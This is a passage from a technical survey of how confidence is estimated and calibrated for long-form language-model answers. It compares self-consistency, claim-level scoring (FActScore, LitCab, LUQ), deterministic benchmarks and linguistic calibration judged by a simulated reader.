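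Comparing two simpler versions of self-consistency tests whether the full distribution is useful. Both measure how many words the samples share, but one averages these similarities into a single score and the other keeps them as a distribution. Their averages are identical, so the correlation on ASQA was 27.1% for both. Keeping the distribution improved the level of confidence, lowering the ECE-M from 35.9% to 28.8% and raising selective F1 from 5.2% to 33.5%. Comparing factual claims instead of words then improved both the level of confidence and the ranking, lowering the ECE-M to 18.3% and raising the correlation to 46.8%.

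The ECE-M of 64.5% for self-consistency on the news summaries probably reflects a difference in scale between self-consistency scores and quality grades. Two good summaries can select different points from the same article, so the share of matching sentences need not equal a quality grade of 0.8.

Researchers could correct such a mismatch with a sample of graded answers. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) similarly map a model grader's scores onto human scores so that the two overall distributions match, while respecting the order of the levels. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, bin-based recalibration methods kept the ECE much lower through most of a long answer but did badly near the beginning.

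### Model size and calibration

Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models are not necessarily better calibrated. The table gives the ECE-M and the correlation in percent, using self-consistency for ASQA and QAMPARI and self-evaluation for the other tasks.

| Task | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 15.9 / 48.0 | 14.7 / 44.3 | 26.7 / 30.5 |
| QAMPARI | 30.5 / 46.0 | 29.3 / 17.1 | 23.7 / 44.4 |
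| ELI5 | 36.0 / 21.8 | 32.8 / 18.8 | 32.7 / 26.2 |
| News summaries | 12.6 / 19.5 | 13.8 / 6.4 | 7.8 / 17.0 |

The two Llama-2 models offer the cleanest comparison of sizes, and which size does better depends on the measure. The larger model had lower ECE-M on three of the four tasks, but the smaller one had higher correlation on all four. Most of these differences are small. The large gap in correlation on QAMPARI is unlikely to be due to chance with 500 questions, but the gap on the news summaries could be.

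GPT-3.5 wrote the best answers to the ASQA questions, with an average score of 72.6%, but had the worst ECE-M and the lowest correlation of the five models. It still had the highest selective F1 (76.7%), because having more good answers raises that score even if the model selects answers poorly. Vicuna had the highest correlations on ASQA and QAMPARI and the lowest average scores. Huang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning harmed the calibration of the other models. Another possible reason is that a stronger model's grades may vary less, which can lower their correlation with its confidence.

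Newer evidence also suggests that ability does not guarantee calibration. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with their accuracy on proof problems. At the highest level of confidence, the gap was 0.008 for GPT-5.2 and 0.05 for Claude 4.5 Opus, but most models' high confidence was too unreliable to serve as a safeguard. The paper suggests that the best-calibrated models may have had extra training that tied confidence to correctness.

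### Training a model on grades of long answers

Huang and colleagues also tried to improve calibration on ASQA by fine-tuning three versions of Llama-2 13B. The first learned to evaluate answers. To create its training data, five models answered training questions, and GPT-4 gave each answer a grade and an explanation. Llama-2 13B then learned to produce both from 1,800 examples, using low-rank adapters. The second version learned only to answer questions, from 80% of ASQA's training data, and the third learned both tasks.

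| Confidence method | Training data | ECE-M | Correlation | Selective F1 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | None | 30.3% | 18.1% | 50.8% | 51.3% |
| Self-evaluation | Grades | 32.4% | 13.6% | 52.3% | 49.2% |
| Self-evaluation | Answers | 26.2% | 20.0% | 53.4% | 52.1% |
| Self-evaluation | Both | 20.2% | 23.9% | 46.6% | 50.1% |
| Self-consistency | None | 15.9% | 48.0% | 47.5% | 51.3% |
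| Self-consistency | Grades | 13.6% | 46.9% | 56.1% | 49.2% |
| Self-consistency | Answers | 14.5% | 58.9% | 59.5% | 52.1% |
| Self-consistency | Both | 12.2% | 54.5% | 50.7% | 50.1% |

Training on grades alone made self-evaluation slightly worse on ECE-M and correlation, even though it trained the model to grade answers. With 500 questions, a correlation of this size has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the drop in correlation from 18.1% to 13.6% could be chance. But the results show no sign of the improvement that calibration-tuning brought on short answers.

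Training on both kinds of data lowered the ECE-M of self-evaluation by 10 points. Training on answers alone, with no graded examples, lowered it by about 4 points. The best-trained self-evaluation was still worse than untrained self-consistency on both ECE-M and correlation.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the task may be too complex or that low-rank adapters may be too limited. The adapters are unlikely to be the main problem, because calibration-tuning used them too. The amount of data may matter. Kapoor and colleagues needed only about 1,000 graded short answers to beat the untrained query, but choosing among six grades probably takes more examples than choosing between yes and no.

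Several other differences could be responsible. Calibration-tuning applies its loss to a single reply, while Huang and colleagues' model was trained on the explanation as well as the grade. If an explanation has 60 tokens and every token counts equally, the grade accounts for less than 2% of the loss, and most of the training would go into imitating GPT-4's wording.

The training answers also came from five models of varying quality, including ChatGPT. A model that learns how often this mixture gets each grade may overestimate the grades of its own answers. That would raise the ECE-M, but it wouldn't explain a lower correlation. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, predictors of short-answer correctness improved when they were trained on answers from several models, so the mixture is probably not harmful in itself.

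The two methods also differ in how they use the trained model. Kapoor and colleagues had the original model answer, then read the exact probabilities from the tuned copy. Huang and colleagues had the tuned model write new answers, which scored slightly lower on average, and then grade each one ten times. A closer equivalent of calibration-tuning would train only on the grade, use the model's own answers, and read the probabilities of the six grades directly. Huang and colleagues did not test these changes, so their result is weak evidence against training on partial correctness.

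Training on reference answers probably helped self-consistency by making the samples more alike when the model knew the facts. Huang and colleagues report that the model became more confident as measured by self-consistency. The correlation rose from 48.0% to 58.9%, so the extra agreement was concentrated in the better answers.

### Sampling temperature and source documents

Calibration also improved on all three measures as Huang and colleagues raised Llama-2 13B's sampling temperature from 0.2 to 1, while the average score first rose and then fell. Changing the sampling temperature produces different answers, so it can change their ranking, unlike temperature scaling, which only adjusts the confidence after an answer is written.

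A low temperature hides the model's uncertainty, as it does with repeated self-grades. Suppose a model would give three conflicting answers with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. At 0.2, the most likely answer has a probability of 97%, so the samples nearly always agree, even when that answer is wrong. Huang and colleagues used 0.6 in their main experiments, which would give the most likely answer a probability of 73%. Self-consistency might therefore have done better in the main comparison at a higher temperature, though the answers might have been somewhat worse.

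Giving the models documents that contained the answer affected calibration less than quality. On ASQA, Llama-2 13B's average score rose from 51.3% to 65.8%, but its ECE-M rose from 15.9% to 17.5% and its correlation barely changed. GPT-3.5's ECE-M fell from 26.7% to 24.9%, and its correlation fell from 30.5% to 27.0%.

Huang and colleagues also took a weighted average of the self-evaluation and self-consistency distributions. On ASQA, some of these averages had a higher correlation than either method alone, but the other measures did not improve in the same way.

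### Passing doubtful questions to a stronger model

These distributions can help save money by limiting the use of an expensive model to questions where a cheap one has low confidence in its answer. Huang and colleagues had Llama-2 13B answer first. They kept its answer if it gave a probability of at least τ_c that the answer would reach the score τ_s, and otherwise passed the question to GPT-4. Raising τ_c sends more questions to GPT-4, which costs more.

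If τ_s = 1 and τ_c = 0.5 for the ten invented answers, the cheap model keeps answers 1 to 5, three of which are fully correct. If the stronger model gets 80% of the other five questions fully right, seven of the ten final answers are fully correct. Sending five randomly chosen questions to the stronger model would give an average of 5.5. The constant forecast with a perfect ECE-M could do no better than random, because it is the same for every question.

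On ASQA and QAMPARI, self-consistency generally gave the highest share of answers that reached the required score for a given number of calls to GPT-4, followed by self-evaluation. The version of self-consistency that averages the similarities into a single score did about as well as choosing at random which questions to pass to GPT-4. This result is a more convincing argument for keeping the distribution than its lower ECE-M, because it shows an effect on a decision.

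Counting only GPT-4 calls would overstate the savings, because self-consistency needs ten answers from the cheap model for every question, and on ASQA a second model also has to compare their claims. GPT-4 both graded the ASQA answers and wrote the replacements, so a bias toward its own writing could have exaggerated the benefit of passing questions on. That bias would not explain why some methods did better than random selection, which also used GPT-4's answers.

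## Confidence in single sentences and claims

A distribution over a whole answer can show that about a quarter of the answer is probably wrong, but not which quarter. The alternative is to split the answer into sentences or claims, grade each one as right or wrong, and compare each grade with the confidence in that sentence or claim. Because the grades are binary, the ordinary ECE, Brier score and AUROC apply again.

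### From an answer to graded claims

The usual procedure comes from *FActScore* (2023), a measure of the factual accuracy of long texts. A language model breaks a text into short statements that each contain one piece of information, and a checker decides whether a source such as Wikipedia supports each one. The score is the share of statements that are supported. Each text contained 26 to 41 statements, and having people check them cost $4 per text, so most later work uses language models for the checking too.

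Calibration research also needs a confidence for each claim, which sometimes requires finding the words in the answer that the claim came from. The pipeline then has four steps (extraction, evidence, verdict and alignment with the text), and each adds errors.

The measured accuracy of the earlier answer about Alaska depends on how its claims are extracted. It contained five claims, and only the year of statehood was wrong, so 80% were right. If the extractor leaves "Alaska became the 49th state in 1960" as one claim, there are four claims and 75% are right. If the grader marks the two sentences instead, 50% are right. A confidence can therefore be calibrated only for a particular way of splitting the answer. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) reports that a single extraction pass often left several claims in one sentence, and adds a second pass to split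 them further. A claim must also make sense alone, since nobody can check "it became the 49th state" without knowing what "it" is.

The next step is to find evidence for or against each claim. If the only verdicts are "supported" and "unsupported", a true claim that the source doesn't mention counts as wrong. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) adds a third verdict, "insufficient evidence". In an audit of 100 claims from biographies, the evidence supported 83, contradicted five and was insufficient for 12. The model's average confidence was 91.9% for the supported claims and 83.0% for the contradicted ones. Without the 12 unclear claims, its accuracy is 94% and its average confidence 91%, so it looks slightly underconfident. If those 12 count as wrong, its accuracy falls to 83%, and it looks overconfident unless its average confidence in them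 was below about 21%.

The verdicts can be wrong even when the evidence is good. In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) manually checked 30 samples of GPT's extraction and grading and found an error rate of 6.4%, which includes missing claims, claims split too finely and wrong verdicts. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* derives how random grading errors affect the AUROC. If right and wrong claims are equally common, a share e of wrong verdicts lowers a true AUROC of A by about e(2A − 1). If all of the 6.4% were random wrong verdicts, a true AUROC of 0.88 would therefore appear as 0.83.

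Grading errors also distort measured calibration, because a model looks overconfident when the grader rejects a true claim. After the biography audit corrected the grading of some short answers, such as "Hazell" for "James Hazell", the accuracy of two models rose by three and four points and their measured calibration improved substantially.

When confidence comes from token probabilities, it depends on which text in the answer is matched to each claim. *LitCab* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023) uses GPT-3.5 to find the passage behind each claim. GPT-3.5 may reword the passage, so the method matches its reply to the sentence in the answer that shares the longest string with it. The confidence is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the matched text. Two claims that match the same text get the same confidence, so if a sentence correctly said that Alaska was the 49th state but gave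 the wrong year, this method could not assign the two claims different confidences.

In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid the matching by computing the probability of the extracted claim itself. But GPT-4o-mini worded that claim, so the probability partly reflects how likely the answering model is to use that wording.

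### LitCab and LUQ

LitCab is also a training method. It freezes the language model and adds one linear layer, with less than 2% as many parameters as the model, which adjusts the logits of every token. For a right claim with confidence p and a wrong one with confidence p′, the training loss is

max(0, 1 + p′ − p)

Both confidences are between 0 and 1, so the expression is never negative and the loss is 1 + p′ − p. The loss falls as the confidence in right claims rises above the confidence in wrong ones. If the layer cannot distinguish right claims from wrong ones, p equals p′ and the loss is 1 at any level of confidence, so minimizing it does not move the confidence towards the share of claims that are right.

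Liu and colleagues tested the method on CaT, their collection of eight tasks with answers ranging from phrases to paragraphs. For Llama-2 7B, the average ECE fell from 13.7% to 9.3%. More than half of that improvement came from the lists in QAMPARI, where the ECE fell from 29.0% to 9.6%. On biographies, the ECE fell only from 16.9% to 16.6%.

Temperature scaling raised the ECE on biographies to 24.6%. The researchers had no reference biographies to fit the temperature on, so they used the model's own correct claims. Overconfidence cannot be detected from data without wrong claims. Larger models in the same family were better calibrated on short phrases but not necessarily on longer texts.

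LitCab needs access to a model's internal states. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LUQ*, need only text. They sample several answers to the same question and use a classifier to compare each sentence of one answer with each of the other answers. The classifier produces a logit for entailment (the other answer supports the sentence), one for contradiction and one for neither. LUQ ignores the last and calculates

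support = exp(l_e) / (exp(l_e) + exp(l_c))

where l_e and l_c are the logits for entailment and contradiction. The average over all sentences and all the other answers is the confidence in the answer. LUQ's uncertainty score for a question is one minus this confidence, averaged over the sampled answers. On biographies, its correlation with the FActScore ranged from −0.60 for GPT-4 to −0.85 for Gemini 1.0 Pro. A version that compared separate facts instead of sentences did better still. The goal was to rank answers by accuracy, and the researchers explicitly set calibration aside.

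LUQ's formula ignores the neutral class, so its support score can be misleading when another answer doesn't mention a fact. Suppose the classifier gives entailment a probability of 0.02, contradiction 0.01 and neutral 0.97. The formula then gives a support score of 0.67, although the other answer contains almost no evidence either way.

### Atomic calibration

Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared two kinds of methods for estimating a model's confidence in single claims. *Generative* methods sample 20 more answers and check whether they agree with the claim, while *discriminative* methods prompt the model to judge the claim.

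One generative method divides the number of samples that support the claim by the total number of samples. The other divides it by the number of samples that support or contradict the claim. If 12 samples support a claim, two contradict it and six don't mention it, the confidence is 0.60 by the first formula and 0.86 by the second. Of the three discriminative methods, one uses the probability of "True" for the claim alone, another uses the same probability with the topic as context, and the third uses a written rating from 0 to 10.

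The experiments covered seven open models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models wrote biographies of 500 people, answered 1,140 questions on 38 topics (LongFact), and described 7,917 things that users had asked chatbots about (WildHallu). GPT-4o extracted the claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google Search. For whole answers, Zhang and colleagues compared the average confidence of the claims with the share that were right. For Llama 3 8B, the table gives the ECE and then the AUROC for claims, and only the ECE for whole answers.

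| Method | Biographies, claims | Biographies, whole answers | WildHallu, claims | WildHallu, whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support among all samples | 10.0% / 0.831 | 5.6% | 11.1% / 0.820 | 7.8% |
| Support against contradiction | 37.4% / 0.642 | 35.8% | 21.9% / 0.654 | 22.0% |
| "True", claim alone | 32.6% / 0.745 | 27.2% | 19.2% / 0.793 | 14.4% |
| "True", with context | 35.5% / 0.745 | 34.0% | 12.5% / 0.835 | 9.5% |
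| Rating from 0 to 10 | 26.8% / 0.711 | 25.7% | 5.3% / 0.798 | 3.6% |

Leaving out samples that don't mention a claim nearly quadrupled the ECE on biographies and made the ranking much worse, probably because a model that invents a detail about someone's life often doesn't repeat it in other samples.

Calibration was nearly always worse for claims than for whole answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model can look well calibrated on answers and still be poorly calibrated on claims. With the "True" method in context, Mistral 7B had an ECE of 8.3% on whole biographies and 24.8% on the claims in them.

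Part of this difference arises because averaging over the claims in an answer cancels errors. Suppose every answer has one claim with a confidence of 0.9 and a 70% chance of being right, and another with a confidence of 0.3 and a 50% chance. The average confidence and the average accuracy are both 0.6, so the whole answers look perfectly calibrated, but the ECE for the claims is 0.2. A good ECE for whole answers is therefore weak evidence that the confidence in any one claim is calibrated, and the difference doesn't show that models assess whole answers better than single claims.

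Averaging the claim scores also gave much better calibration than asking the model about the whole answer. On Llama 3 8B's biographies, the probability of "True" for the whole text had an ECE of 45.1%, against 5.6% for the best average. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the label was the share of correct claims. A model that correctly gives a long biography almost no chance of being entirely true will look badly calibrated if 60% of its claims are right.

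The discriminative methods improved with larger models. On biographies, the written rating had an ECE of 41.5% with Qwen2 7B and 11.4% with Qwen2 72B, while the share of supporting samples had an ECE of about 11% with both.

The two classes of method make different mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues combined them. One of their formulas starts from a weighted average of two scores, A and B, and shifts the weight according to the difference between them. Written out, the new score is

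combined score = weighted average − γ(B − A)²

with γ a small constant such as 0.1. It therefore lowers the confidence whenever the methods disagree. Combining support among all samples with the written rating gave an ECE of 4.1% on Llama 3 8B's biographies, compared with 10.9% for the plain weighted average, while the AUROC rose only from 0.844 to 0.852. Like the extra penalty in RL-ARC, the formula mostly helps by reducing overconfidence. On LongFact, where Qwen2 7B was already close to calibrated, the plain average did slightly better (2.6% against 2.9%).

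### Claims and sentences in newer models

In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison of methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick. The models wrote biographies and answered 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For each combination of model and dataset, the best method's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.80 for claims and from 0.57 to 0.72 for sentences.

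Sentences are harder than claims because one wrong claim makes the whole sentence wrong. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, 72% of the claims were right but only 46% of the sentences were. The researchers also left out subjective claims but kept every sentence, which somewhat favours the claims.

The simplest sampling method scores a claim by the average probability that the other samples entail it. Its AUROC was the best or within 0.01 of the best in all ten combinations. The method also beat LUQ's formula, which ignores neutral comparisons, in all ten. Using more than five samples brought almost no further improvement.

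A more elaborate method turns each claim into a question and checks whether the model answers it consistently. It did poorly because many claims can't be turned into a question with a single right answer. For the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor", the obvious question is what her profession was, but she is also a comedian, a writer and a presenter, so the model can give different answers that are all true.

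Few of the claim-level methods had an ECE below 10%, so their raw scores are better for ranking claims than as probabilities. Abbasli and colleagues try to correct this by rescaling the claim scores on held-out data, though they tested their method on short questions rather than long answers. On trivia questions, GPT-4o's ECE was 0.6% with their method and 9.6% with temperature scaling of the ordinary answer probability. However, their method was worse at identifying mistakes, with an AUROC of 0.623 against 0.765 for temperature scaling.

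On TruthfulQA, a set of questions based on common misconceptions, the method's ECE rose to 41.2%, compared with 11.8% for temperature scaling. GPT-4o stated the misconceptions fluently and rated them as true. Splitting an answer into claims doesn't improve calibration when the model gives high confidence to false claims.

### Tests with exact answers

All of these results depend on a language model's judgments. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* avoids this by using SALT, a benchmark whose long answers a program can check exactly. The main tasks are two kinds of matrix product, the output of a Python function, logical deduction, complementary DNA sequences, and collecting all the words of one category from a passage. In a matrix, for example, a small unit is one number and a larger unit is a whole row. The researchers tested more than 50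 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, mainly with confidence scores based on token probabilities.

The scores ranked whole lines significantly better than single units. They did especially badly when the researchers compared only units from the same answer, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.7 for many models, often close to chance. A score can do well across many answers just by being higher on easy questions, but someone checking one answer needs to know which part is wrong. The AUROCs above 0.8 in the atomic calibration experiments pool claims about famous and obscure people, so they may overstate how well the scores would identify mistakes in a single biography.

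The best size for a unit probably depends on the kind of text and on the source of the confidence. This may explain why SALT's result seems to contradict that of Bouchard and colleagues, who got better rankings with smaller units. Their small units were claims, which are complete statements that they could compare with other sampled answers. A single number in a matrix is only a few tokens long, so its probability is a noisier signal than that of a row, which contains more tokens.

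In a test of how errors spread, when 15% of the earlier units in an answer were wrong, only about half of the next units were right. This alone doesn't prove that one error causes another, because difficult questions produce more errors throughout. SALT also requires every unit to be in the right position, so a single omission can make all the later units count as wrong.

They therefore edited the models' own answers on the DNA task. They kept the prompt fixed, changed some right units to wrong ones or the reverse, and had the model write the next unit again. On average, corrupting earlier units lowered the next unit's chance of being right by 23 percentage points, and correcting them raised it by 12. The correctness of the whole preceding text had about twice as much effect as that of the last ten units. Length also seemed to lower accuracy, but most of that decline happened within the first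 67 units.

This result is more striking because the units in the DNA task are logically independent. Each correct letter depends only on the input, so an earlier mistake in the answer should not lead to another. However, randomly inserted errors may have different effects from a model's natural ones, and results from DNA sequences may not apply to biographies.

Reasoning before answering made the models more accurate but weakened the ranking. Compared with otherwise identical models, those trained to reason had 78% higher precision, the share of generated units that were right. The paper's main text reports that their ECE improved by 61% and their AUROC fell by 23%, while an appendix gives median changes of about 16% and 5%. Both sets of figures show the same trade-off, but its size is unclear. Based on a statistical analysis, the paper attributes the better calibration to the higher accuracy,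 not to any separate benefit of reasoning.

One likely cause is that the scores came from the tokens of the final answer, which are almost certain once the reasoning has reached that answer, as with the multiple-choice letters that Michael and colleagues studied. Reasoning may also fix the errors that were easiest to detect and leave those the model makes confidently.

### From claims to a whole answer

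If the confidence in every claim is perfectly calibrated, the confidences give the expected share of correct claims in the whole answer, though not necessarily the full distribution of correctness. For five claims with confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the expected number of correct claims is the sum, 3.7, so the expected share is 0.74. This holds however the errors are related, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

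The chance that all five are right does depend on how the errors are related. If they are independent, it is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.19

If the errors are fully nested, then whenever a claim is right, every claim with a higher confidence is right too. All five are then right whenever the least certain one is, which has a probability of 0.5. At the other extreme, the errors could overlap as little as possible. The probabilities of error add up to 1.3, so there could always be either one or two errors.

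| Right claims | Errors avoid each other | Independent errors | Nested errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The claims are equally well calibrated in all three cases, and the expected share is always 0.74. But the chance of a flawless answer ranges from zero to one half, and the chance that most of the answer is wrong ranges from zero to 20%. The missing information is the covariance between claims, a measure of how far two claims tend to be right or wrong together. For n claims with confidences pᵢ, the variance of the share correct is

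(1/n²) × [Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + 2 Σ Cov(i, j)]

where the second sum covers every pair of claims. The claim confidences determine only the first sum. In the example, the standard deviation of the share correct is 0.09 when the errors avoid each other, 0.18 when they are independent and 0.32 when they are nested.

SALT's results suggest that errors in long answers tend to occur together. Suppose each of five claims has a 90% chance of being right if all the earlier ones are right, and a 40% chance otherwise. The chance of a flawless answer is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. Over many answers, the five claims are right 90%, 85%, 81%, 76% and 73% of the time. Multiplying these calibrated figures, which assumes the claims are independent, gives only 0.34. That assumption makes a flawless answer look less likely than it is and understates the risk of an answer that is mostly wrong.

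Errors in ordinary prose can also occur together. If a model confuses two people with the same name, the birthplace, employer and awards in its biography may all be wrong. Abbasli and colleagues list confidence for interdependent claims as an open problem. One way to estimate the dependence would be to grade every claim in a sample of answers and count how often claims are wrong together. Another is to grade whole answers, as Huang and colleagues do, and calibrate the distribution of those grades separately.

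Bouchard and colleagues compared several ways to combine claim scores. The plain average generally had the highest correlation with the share of correct claims, and using the lowest score instead reduced the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17. This is consistent with the derivation, in which the expected share depends only on the average. The average is not a suitable measure for a reader who needs every claim to be correct.

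### What claim scores leave out

Claim scores cover only what the answer contains. An answer about a medicine can list ten common side effects correctly, with perfectly calibrated confidence in each, and omit a dangerous one. FActScore has the same limit because it measures the share of stated facts that have support. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists further assumptions behind FActScore: that whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, that all facts are equally important, and that information in the source doesn't conflict or overlap. Under equal weighting, a wrong dose counts as much as a wrong year of approval, and padding an answer with easy, irrelevant facts improves its score.

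Splitting a text into claims can also remove the links between them. "The company failed because its founder left" could become two true claims, that the company failed and that its founder left, even if the founder's departure didn't cause the failure.

Omissions become a practical problem when developers use confidence scores to delete doubtful claims. Bouchard and colleagues removed the less confident half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, and the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. Of every 100 claims, the filter removed about 23 false ones and 27 true ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the reader needs the missing facts, and neither the accuracy nor the calibration of the remaining claims measures this. Some newer training methods, such as the one in *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), aim for claims that cover the question and are correct.

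## Confidence wording judged by the reader's forecasts

Readers see only the text of an answer, not the confidence scores calculated for its sentences and claims. The text may include wording such as "I'm fairly sure" or "there is a 70% chance". In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) judge this wording by its effect on the reader. Under their definition, a model is calibrated if people who rely on its text make calibrated forecasts when they later answer related questions.

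### The definition and what it guarantees

A user gives the model a query q, such as "Write a paragraph about tanagers", and the model writes a text z. Later the user faces a question x with a true answer y, such as what type of creature a tanager is. The *reader* is a function f that turns the question and the text into a forecast f(x, z), which gives each possible answer a probability. The model is *linguistically calibrated* for that reader if these forecasts are calibrated over the queries, texts and questions that occur. In the strictest version,

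P(the answer is y | f(x, z) = p) = p_y for every forecast p and every answer y

Calibration requires that, across all cases in which the reader gives one answer a 70% probability, another 20% and a third 10%, those answers are right 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. A weaker version considers only the reader's top answer, which must be right 70% of the time when the reader gives it a 70% probability.

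Band and colleagues use a 2021 theorem by Shengjia Zhao and colleagues to connect each version to a guarantee about decisions. The weaker version covers decisions about whether to answer or decline. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and 0.3 for "I don't know", so answering is worthwhile when the probability of being right is above 0.7. After reading a text, the reader gives their top answer a probability of 0.9 on half the questions and 0.5 on the rest, and these probabilities are calibrated. The reader answers the first half, with an average penalty of 0.1, and declines the rest, with a penalty of 0.3 each. The overall average is 0.2, which the reader can calculate in advance. If the text had made the reader 90% sure every time, the reader would have answered every question and expected an average penalty of 0.1, but the actual average would have been 0.3.

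The guarantee is that no other rule for using the same forecasts does better on average. It doesn't ensure that the forecasts are informative. A text that always left the reader 70% sure would also be calibrated here, but the loss would be 0.3 whether the reader answered or declined. The strictest version extends the guarantee to every possible set of losses but is very hard to achieve in practice.

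### Training with a simulated reader

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA questions, which they turned into requests for a paragraph. The model first wrote eight paragraphs for each of 10,000 requests. Anthropic's Claude 2 then summarised each set of eight into one paragraph, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If six of the eight paragraphs named the same book, for example, the summary could give that book a 75% chance. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on these summaries so that it learned to write similar paragraphs in one attempt, without the eight samples or Claude 2.

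The second step was reinforcement learning. The model wrote a paragraph, and a simulated reader used it to answer the original question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the true answer. Calling Claude for every forecast would have been too expensive, so the researchers trained two smaller models to imitate it. One lists the possible answers in the paragraph, and the other gives each answer a probability.

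Because the second model rates each answer separately, the probabilities may not add up to 1. The reward therefore includes a penalty of λ|1 − Z|, where Z is their sum. Without it, the model could increase its reward by writing paragraphs that made every answer look likely. Multiplying probabilities that sum to 1 by a factor Z raises the logarithm by ln Z, which is never more than Z − 1, so for any λ above 1 the penalty for inflating them exceeds the increase. Band and colleagues set λ to 5.

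One test question asks what Hiram Percy Maxim, who invented the car muffler, also invented for guns. The answer is the silencer. The trained model's paragraph gave a 50% chance to the Maxim gun, 25% to the silencer and 25% to the machine gun. A reader who adopts these numbers gives the silencer a probability of 0.25, which scores ln 0.25 = −1.39. A comparison model, trained only for accuracy, stated without hedging that Maxim invented the Maxim machine gun. A reader who believes this gives the silencer a probability of zero, which the training procedure raises to 0.0001, so the score would be ln 0.0001 = −9.21.

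On another question, both models correctly named *Treasure Island*. The comparison model's certainty would score 0, and the calibrated model's 75% would score −0.29. Hedging therefore lowers the score slightly when the first guess is right, but raises it much more when the guess is wrong.

This reward depends only on the probability the reader assigns to the true answer, so a paragraph that leads the reader away from the truth always scores worse. The reward therefore doesn't encourage deliberately wrong answers, unlike a reward for correctness with a logarithmic penalty.

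### Results from 2024

The researchers tested the model on new TriviaQA questions, questions from the quiz show Jeopardy, school science (SciQ) and biomedicine (BioASQ). They also had it write biographies and graded every claim in them. Claude acted as the reader. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy of the reader's top answer and then the ECE, except that the biography figures are for single claims.

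| Test | Llama, trained for accuracy | Llama, summaries only | Llama, summaries and reinforcement learning | GPT-4, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.3% / 0.37 | 61.0% / 0.17 | 64.7% / 0.11 | 78.0% / 0.22 |
| Jeopardy | 64.1% / 0.36 | 62.5% / 0.16 | 65.7% / 0.09 | 77.6% / 0.22 |
| SciQ | 56.1% / 0.44 | 54.9% / 0.31 | 56.9% / 0.21 | 66.2% / 0.34 |
| BioASQ | 38.0% / 0.62 | 38.5% / 0.39 | 38.9% / 0.34 | 62.1% / 0.38 |
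| Biographies | 39.9% / 0.60 | 44.5% / 0.30 | 46.8% / 0.27 | 71.8% / 0.28 |

Reinforcement learning improved both accuracy and calibration on every test. The comparison with the accuracy-trained model is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers assumed that a reader of that model's paragraphs would be 100% confident. That model's ECE therefore equals its error rate, and almost any sensible hedging would reduce it. Adding eight example summaries to the original Llama model's prompt already lowered its ECE on TriviaQA to 0.26. With the same kind of prompt, GPT-4 had an accuracy of 80% there and an ECE of 0.12, close to the trained Llama model's 0.11.

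Calibration transferred only partly to new subjects. The expected calibration error was three times as high on biomedical questions as on trivia, so a doctor could not assume the stated percentages were accurate. On biographies, some of the gain in accuracy came from vaguer claims, which are easier to get right. For instance, the trained model's paragraph about Maxim ends with the vague claim that he was influential, stated as certain.

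### Whether the simulated reader stands for people

Band and colleagues also tested the paragraphs on human readers, using 1,008 TriviaQA questions. With these readers, the fully trained model had an accuracy of 60.1% and an ECE of 0.12, almost the same ECE as with Claude.

This is weaker evidence about ordinary readers than it seems. The researchers screened 117 crowdworkers with unambiguous examples, kept the best 15, and later removed five whose agreement with Claude had dropped sharply. This made the remaining readers more like the simulated one. The researchers also told the workers to read the paragraphs literally and ignore what they already knew. The workers could see the correct answer, because they had to mark whether the paragraph's top answer matched it. These conditions made the task closer to extracting a number from a text than to making a forecast.

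Even so, the correlation between the workers' confidence and Claude's was only 0.63 for the fully trained model. The workers' correlation with each other was 0.89 in a small sample that more than one worker had rated. Two readers can disagree about individual paragraphs and still have a similar ECE, because the ECE averages over many paragraphs.

Readers also respond to features of a text other than its confidence statements. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) varied the wording and length of models' explanations. People were appropriately less confident in an answer when the explanation included "I am not sure" than when it included "I am somewhat sure". But length also changed their confidence, even though the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Two texts with identical hedges can therefore produce different forecasts. This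 supports judging calibration by the reader, but it also requires a simulated reader that reacts to style as people do.

### How people and models read "possible"

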